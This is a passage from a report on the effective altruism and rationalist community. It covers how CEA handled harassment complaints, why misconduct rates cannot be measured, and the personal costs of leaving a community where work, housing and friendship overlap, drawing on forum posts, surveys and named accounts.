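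#### Later reforms

Messinger, a manager on Wise's team who oversaw its internal review, said that after the review more than one person saw most cases, and staff handed over a case sooner if they knew someone involved. A new system was meant to alert staff when different colleagues received complaints about the same person. The team had consulted seven outside professionals in fields such as law and human resources. It had not worked out how to handle complaints about the leaders of its own parent organization, because a suitable outsider might not be willing to help.

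Messinger also tried to lower expectations, writing in another comment that the team did not see "pursuing justice" as its mission and that people who came to it might leave unhappy. That is more honest than promising protection the team cannot give, but a woman in a group house still has no one whose main job is to decide whether her complaint is true.

In a May 2023 update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s community health team announced a tool for mapping who served as staff, directors and advisers across effective altruist organizations, to spot conflicts of interest. The team also said it might do more work in AI safety. It would have less power there, because it can keep someone out of CEA's conferences but not out of an AI company's parties.

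CEA later mishandled a complaint from one of its staff. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Lorenz (2026) wrote that a colleague in CEA's Oxford office had circulated a document describing, in sexualized terms, an assault she had suffered outside work. Senior managers, including the chief executive, received the document and took no protective action for about nine months. Lorenz knew about the document only because one recipient told her informally.

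An outside lawyer found that the document was harassment, but CEA planned to keep both employees, under a no-contact order, in an organization of about 50 people, and suggested assigned mealtimes and walking routes. Lorenz resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague then left, CEA hired an experienced human resources manager, and Lorenz accepted a settlement that left her free to write about the case. She could not tell whether the appeal or her plan to publish had led to these outcomes.

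CEA's chief executive apologized publicly. He said that the person who wrote the document had taken it to human resources to complain about a co-worker's behavior, and that managers had focused on those complaints when they should also have investigated the rest. Lorenz found this hard to believe because so many people had read the document. This happened in an ordinary office with a legal department, not in a Berkeley group house, so separating home from work would not have prevented it. Lorenz's description of senior colleagues who seemed unwilling to disagree with their leaders would fit many workplaces.

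### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The rate of incidents per person can't be calculated reliably because there is no reliable count of incidents or people. Effective altruism has no membership list. More than 6,000 people attended its conferences in 2022, but some went to several, and many people in the movement attend none. No one knows what share of incidents leads to a complaint. The next table assumes 20 complaints a year and one incident per complaint, and uses invented figures for everything else.

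| People in the movement | If people report every incident | If people report one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 in 300 people a year | 1 in 30 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 people a year | 1 in 100 |

The highest rate is more than thirty times the lowest, and the table still counts every complaint as misconduct, although Wise's case list shows that not every complaint was. The table also omits incidents in group houses that no one reported to CEA. Rates for the Bay Area alone are more uncertain, because CEA's figures cover the whole movement and leave out many rationalists.

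An average for the whole community could also hide what women experience. In a 2020 survey, more than 70% of effective altruists were men. Suppose one man in ten mistreats a woman, and no two men mistreat the same woman. In a group of 70 men and 30 women, seven of the 30 women, or 23%, would be mistreated. In a group of 30 men and 70 women, three of the 70 women, or 4%, would be. Women in the first group would be right that their community is worse for them, even though its men behave no worse than men elsewhere.

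*EA sexual harassment*, a skeptical forum post, argues that nobody has shown effective altruism to be unusually bad, and asks for better data. CEA had begun to collect some. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, from February 2023, announced a project that also covered non-binary and trans people in the movement. By May, CEA had analyzed event surveys and its own case records and hoped to publish findings soon. The forum post reports that the project later included about 40 interviews, but the poster could not find any published results. Without them, claims that effective altruism is worse than other communities and claims that it is no worse are equally poorly supported.

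In October 2026 Lorenz and two colleagues began collecting reports of harassment and discrimination themselves, focusing on AI safety. They plan to ask Coefficient Giving and other funders to require minimum standards from the organizations they fund (Lorenz 2026, *Discrimination in AI safety*). One of the three, Sarah Gokhale, works at Coefficient Giving but isn't representing it in this project. She moved to the Bay Area in August and says she sees harassment or discrimination in the field every week. Reports from volunteers can't show how common misconduct is either. But the plan uses the concentration of money that frightened TIME's sources, since a few funders could impose rules on most of the field at once.

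### Accusations and disagreement about AI

The trouble in these cases never began with someone's opinion about AI. Lucretia wanted to work on alignment and Lorenz calls AI risk an incredibly important problem, but sharing the concern that supposedly binds the community did not protect either of them.

An accusation also threatens a particular person. A man accused of assault may face prison or a ruined reputation, so he has a strong reason to persuade mutual friends that his accuser is lying. A housemate who thinks advanced AI is far off doesn't expose anyone to those risks, although someone whose grant depends on the view that it will arrive soon might prefer that she not share her opinion.

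The accounts are therefore good evidence that friends, employers and event organizers in this network can all turn away from the same person after a single dispute. They are much weaker evidence of how often expressing doubts about AI would lead to the same treatment. But a junior researcher who has watched a colleague lose her friends after a complaint knows how quickly news travels among the people she depends on. Fear may make her careful about everything she says, including what she thinks of AI risk.

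## Leaving, and deciding to stay

Members who are tired of being careful can leave. Leaving has meant closing a forum account for some and finding new work, friends and a city to live in for others. Public accounts of leaving differ so much partly because the community had been a much larger part of some writers' lives than of others'.

### People who left

Qiaochu Yuan was studying for a doctorate in mathematics when he came to believe that AI could end humanity within 20 years. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends. These changes came as he was getting involved, but they would also have left him with less to fall back on if he decided to leave. They seem to have come from his belief more than from overlapping ties, since even someone who lives alone may stop saving for old age if they expect the world to end first.

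Sonia Joseph began reading effective altruist blogs at 12. The debates gave her a sense of community she had missed as an Indian-American girl in suburban Boston. She told TIME that when she was old enough to attend gatherings around Cambridge, Massachusetts, many of the men seemed keen on "pickup artistry", a supposed system for persuading women to have sex. She also said that in 2018 a prominent man in AI research, nearly twice her age, argued over a restaurant meal that relationships between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge. She felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed hearing about it from her. TIME did not name the man.

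Joseph moved away from effective altruism, partly because of how it treated women. She gave up a community she had known since childhood, but kept working on AI after going to Canada. She also remained concerned about AI, since leaving over misconduct is no particular reason to change one's mind about the technology.

Tyler Alterman discovered effective altruism in 2013, moved to the Bay Area, helped build the movement's main conference series and became director of growth at CEA's American branch. In an essay for the movement's 2022 criticism contest, he wrote that an article had persuaded him that $800 could save a child's life. He estimated that he could raise that much in the time it took to watch a movie, and concluded that watching one made him a murderer. So he worked 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends, and gave up art, girlfriends, old friends and calls to his mother.

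When he became severely depressed, he had been out of touch with his old friends for years. Nobody had threatened to cut him off, but his new friends were all colleagues, and he did not dare to ask them for help because it would distract them from saving lives.

He left the startup he had co-founded mostly by not showing up. An affiliate of Leverage Research was paying him a salary, part of which paid for a room, and he tried some of Leverage's experimental therapies. The techniques impressed him, and he still used many of them when he wrote the essay. But they were meant to get people back to work on the world's biggest problems, and he had come to associate recovery with losing himself in that work again. From 2018 to 2021 he did very little, and eventually lived on unemployment checks.

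Alterman blamed a philosophical mistake more than his social circle. He had believed that some outside authority obliged him to help people, and he recovered after deciding that he simply wanted to. He had not stopped fearing AI, since in the essay he still imagines a company or university starting one that destroys the world. He wanted a community in which love and art would not have to compete with doing good, and he did not conclude that people should keep work and friendship apart. In *Communities of belief vs. communities of chemistry (with Tyler Alterman)*, Greenberg later introduced him as a novelist and co-founder of the project FractalU.

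In *Leaning into EA Disillusionment* (2022), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then on OpenAI's board, describes people who become infatuated with effective altruism, begin to doubt it and then distance themselves. She argues that the more they rearrange their lives during the infatuation, the more painful the doubt and distancing are. One of her friends felt unable to think independently about important questions because so much of their career, social life and motivation depended on the movement's beliefs.

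Toner went through her own doubts relatively early and quickly. She called herself "quasi-disillusioned" and stayed involved at a greater distance. She also wrote openly that the claim of a more than 5% chance of human extinction this century has a very different standing from well-grounded claims about where donations do the most good. She reports no lost friends or work, though a board member of a leading AI company could probably say this more easily than a junior employee.

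A reader warned that the movement does not always cause such disillusionment. The reader had been drawn to one demanding circle after another, first social justice groups, then effective altruism and later academic debates in economics. Someone with that history might have been unhappy in effective altruism even with a job and a home outside the movement.

### Keeping some ties and dropping others

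Holly Elmore left effective altruism to work on PauseAI, a campaign to pause the development of advanced AI. In *You Can Just Leave EA*, she argues that people can give up the label and keep the parts of the community they value. She says they can go on talking online, and that friends who would drop them over a label are not good friends. She admits that funding is harder, because accepting money creates a bond. At Rethink Priorities, where she used to work, she says the wish to please Open Philanthropy affected how clearly she could think. Like Joseph, she remained concerned about AI after she left.

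Elizabeth Van Nostrand formally quit effective altruism in 2024 with an announcement on Facebook. Her friend Timothy Telleen-Lawton was curious about her reasons, and they recorded a podcast episode in which each tried to convert the other. According to *Why I Quit Effective Altruism* (2024), he agreed that leaving was right for her but stayed himself. Their friendship evidently survived the disagreement, though they disagreed about whether effective altruists care enough about the truth, not about whether AI is dangerous.

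Leaving can be even easier for people on the edge of the movement. *Why I'm Leaving* is a farewell from someone who had never been very active on the forum and felt that effective altruism had come to value fundraising and community building over concrete progress. The writer planned to keep donating. Some people who leave later return. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts, includes the story of a physics student who discovered the movement at nineteen, had cut ties with it by the following summer, and several years later had a job and friends in it.

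Losing one kind of support does not always mean losing the rest. The anonymous post *From Passion to Depression and Pessimism* describes how its writer gave up a stable job for work that the movement funded, then lost that funding when the funder collapsed. The writer returned to their home country to start a new career and felt that people who had promised help had disappeared. They still valued the community's emotional and social support, so their supports were only partly linked, in the terms of the earlier worked example.

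People who leave to build AI may get a worse reception. One forum writer reported that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called them a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup. The writer thought that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the community. The insult is a direct example of a social penalty for acting against the shared view of AI risk, but the writer was still arguing the point on the movement's own forum.

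### A defense of the overlap

In February 2023, soon after TIME's investigation appeared, a freelancer in London used effective altruism's forum to defend mixing work and social life. Most of her clients were effective altruists, and she knew some of them socially. Many of her friends were also effective altruists, and she was dating two others.

She conceded three drawbacks. Overlapping ties create conflicts of interest, especially where many people are polyamorous. People outside the social scene can miss professional opportunities. And someone who works, lives and sleeps with members of one community finds it very hard to imagine leaving. For a while she had felt so "locked in" that she could not think clearly about whether she agreed with the movement's ideas.

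A session with a coach, Tee Barnett, changed her mind. He pointed out that her friendships had become much deeper than the shared interest that started them, and she concluded that most of her friends would not abandon her if she came to disagree with effective altruism. By her own later judgment, she had overestimated what she would lose by leaving, and this had affected her thinking even though nobody had threatened her. She never tested the new estimate by leaving, and it covered only her friends, so she might still have lost clients.

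Her main argument for the overlap was that people choose it. Effective altruists tend to be altruistic and to enjoy unusual ideas and clear thinking, qualities she wants in friends and partners, so it is unsurprising that they date and befriend each other. She also found that working with friends made her more honest, trusting and motivated. Ordinary companies pay for team-building exercises to get some of the same benefits. She had some awkward moments, such as when a friend did not much like something she had written for them, but she thought the benefits were greater.

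She also pointed out that separating work from friendship is historically unusual. Medieval peasants farmed, worshipped, drank and married among the same people, and her idea of utopia was a close group of friends who chose one another and did whatever work their community needed. The Barotse villagers whom Gluckman studied lived similarly, but a man who left his village lost his land. People can choose a group of friends freely and still find it hard to leave ten years later. The author thought differences in power caused the worst problems, and that a flatter structure might avoid some of them.

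Finally, she could not see how anyone could reduce the overlap without limiting people's freedom to choose whom they date, befriend or live with. She argued that social pressure, though milder than a formal ban, would either prevent good relationships or achieve nothing. She compared it to a stigma against a drug that would have helped someone. She did want organizations to be less cliquish and to hire more people from outside the social scene.

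Some commenters thought she had made ordinary professional rules sound sinister. They argued that a company can forbid managers to date the people they supervise, a charity can forbid staff to date the major donors they look after, and anyone who values the relationship more can change jobs. She largely agreed, but said that love is harder to replace than a reporting line, so if a manager and an employee fell in love, she would congratulate them and find the employee another manager.

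One reader replied that the manager might have abused their power to start the relationship, and that a dean would not congratulate a professor for dating a student. Another imagined a team of five in which the chief executive is dating a colleague, so any new manager would be supervising the boss's partner. Her solution works best in large organizations, but many groups in these networks are small.

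Another commenter doubted that rules about outside relationships would achieve much, because colleagues who meet at work also form alliances. This person preferred bringing in newcomers, who can disrupt such alliances and add new ideas.

Her argument from freedom also supports keeping some ties outside the movement. People are freer when they can leave, and outside friends make leaving easier without requiring anyone to end a relationship. Toner similarly advised people to keep their outside friends and hobbies even before they have any doubts, because she thought that people who believe they could lose their whole support structure over criticism will struggle to think independently.

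### Surveys of why people disengage

Ben West of CEA interviewed about 20 people for *Retention in EA* (February 2021), asking why highly engaged members leave and why they stay. The table shows how many interviewees raised each reason without prompting.

| Reason for leaving | Mentions | Reason for staying | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't find a way to contribute | 11 | Friends and community | 12 |
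| Poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict | 9 | Career benefits | 7 |
| A major life event | 7 | Moral motivation | 6 |
| Burnout or poor mental health | 5 | Responsibility and recognition | 6 |
| | | Learning | 4 |

When a reader asked about the second row, West said that five people had mentioned cultural fit, four had mentioned personal conflict and only one had mentioned a disagreement over causes. One interviewee thought that personal conflict almost always plays some part when a heavily engaged person leaves. Many of the interviewees were describing other people's departures, because West had chosen people whom his colleagues considered knowledgeable about retention.

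Friendship was the most common reason for staying, which fits the theory that social ties make it hard to leave. But it fits a happy community equally well, since people who love their friends would lose a great deal by leaving and may never have wanted to.

The movement's much larger 2019 survey also asked about people who had left. Among respondents who knew such a person, 31% cited a lack of interest in the ideas, 30% bad experiences with other effective altruists, and 25% a lack of friends or community interested in the movement. When the person had been extremely engaged, respondents were more likely to cite bad experiences or changed circumstances, but also more likely to say they did not know the reason.

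The theory that social ties make leaving harder applies mainly to a well-connected minority, since many respondents had too few ties to the movement to feel trapped by them. About half knew at most two effective altruists well enough to ask a favor, and more than a quarter said that having no close friends in the movement kept them from getting more involved. Only 18% knew more than ten people well enough to ask. Of that group, 72% knew someone who had left the movement, compared with about 2% of those who knew nobody well enough to ask.

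After FTX collapsed, many people distanced themselves from effective altruism without leaving it entirely. David Moss, Jamie Elsey and Willem Sleegers surveyed 398 people in December 2023 and early January 2024 for *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Over the previous year, 39% had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Thirty-one percent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, but only 4% had stopped working on all such projects. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 16% said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future was a very important reason.

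In the 2024 survey, respondents who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. But respondents' expectations of still being involved in three years varied little with their views on AI. Most people who think the movement overrates AI therefore don't seem to be leaving. They may be comfortable disagreeing, or the movement may matter to them for other reasons. Some may stay because they would lose too much by leaving, but the survey had no question about this.

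*More empirical data on 'value drift'*, a review of older figures, concluded that highly engaged people drop out less often than earlier estimates had suggested. It counted people as having dropped out only if they had both left the community and stopped doing work that effective altruists commonly consider high-impact. Someone who left every friend and housemate behind but continued to do AI safety research would not count as a dropout. A low rate could therefore exclude many of the departures most relevant to this report.

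### Whose accounts are missing

People badly hurt by a community have the most reason to write about leaving it. Those who still depend on it for money, housing or references have the most reason to keep quiet, and those who left on good terms have little to tell. Toner adds that disillusioned members often fade away because, after spending years on the movement, they don't want to spend more time explaining its faults to people they no longer expect to listen.

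In an invented example, 120 people want to leave. Thirty of them would lose most of their friends and income by leaving, and the other 90 would lose very little. All 90 leave, but only 10 of the 30 do. Five of those 10 later publish an account, as do three of the 90.

| Group | Number of people | Share who lost or would lose heavily |
|---|---|---|
| People who published an account | 8 | 63% |
| People who left | 100 | 10% |
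| People who wanted to leave | 120 | 25% |

A reader of the eight accounts would greatly overestimate how often people lose out by leaving. A study of everyone who had left would underestimate it, because it would miss 20 of the people with the most to lose, who never left.

Writers who sign their names also tend to have support outside the movement. One woman who announced she was stepping back from effective altruism wrote that her main support system had always been outside it, and that this had been crucial. She kept her friends in the movement and stayed in her field of research. She had long feared that open criticism could exclude her from opportunities, and she took the post down for a while before republishing it. Someone with the same fear but no outside support might not have written it.

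Rethink Priorities' *Help Needed Surveying Non-EAs* calls existing information about why people don't engage "both limited and skewed", because most of it comes from people still involved. The organization sought up to 200 people who had never engaged with effective altruism or had fully disengaged. It relied partly on current members to pass the survey on, and warned that the sample would still be unrepresentative. Members can most easily refer former members they are still in touch with, so people who lost all their friends in the movement are the hardest to reach. The survey also excluded anyone still significantly involved, including those who wanted to leave but couldn't.

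### Outside options in 2026

When Jessica Taylor left MIRI in 2017, few employers outside her network wanted the same kind of research. By 2026 a person worried about AI could look for work at several large companies, universities or government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Karnofsky's announcement *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* described such a move, from a funder to an established think tank where he would continue working on AI risk. He was one of the best-known people in the field, so his experience is weak evidence of what a junior researcher could expect.

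Competition for entry has also grown. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. An experienced researcher probably has more choice than in 2017, but a beginner who gives up a position may have trouble getting another.

Universities are a limited substitute for AI companies in some kinds of research. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond an academic budget. Researchers who need to train the largest models will still depend on a few companies, though those who work on theory or policy may not need these resources. The companies employ many people from the Bay Area network, so someone who moves from one to another may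 still have the same colleagues and friends.

People may now find it easier to leave effective altruism while remaining worried about AI. *Effective Altruism in the Age of AGI* (2025) describes an AI safety movement growing alongside effective altruism, which some people regard as a legacy movement. *One Resignation Turned the Embers* argues that even some of the most extreme views of AI risk have reached the general public. People who once had to go to Berkeley to find others who took the risk of extinction from AI seriously can now find them in more places.

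These changes do less for someone who stops believing that AI is dangerous, because a job at a second AI safety employer would rest on the same belief. They would need an employer who values their other skills, and Yuan's unfinished doctorate shows how the belief can lead people to give up such alternatives.
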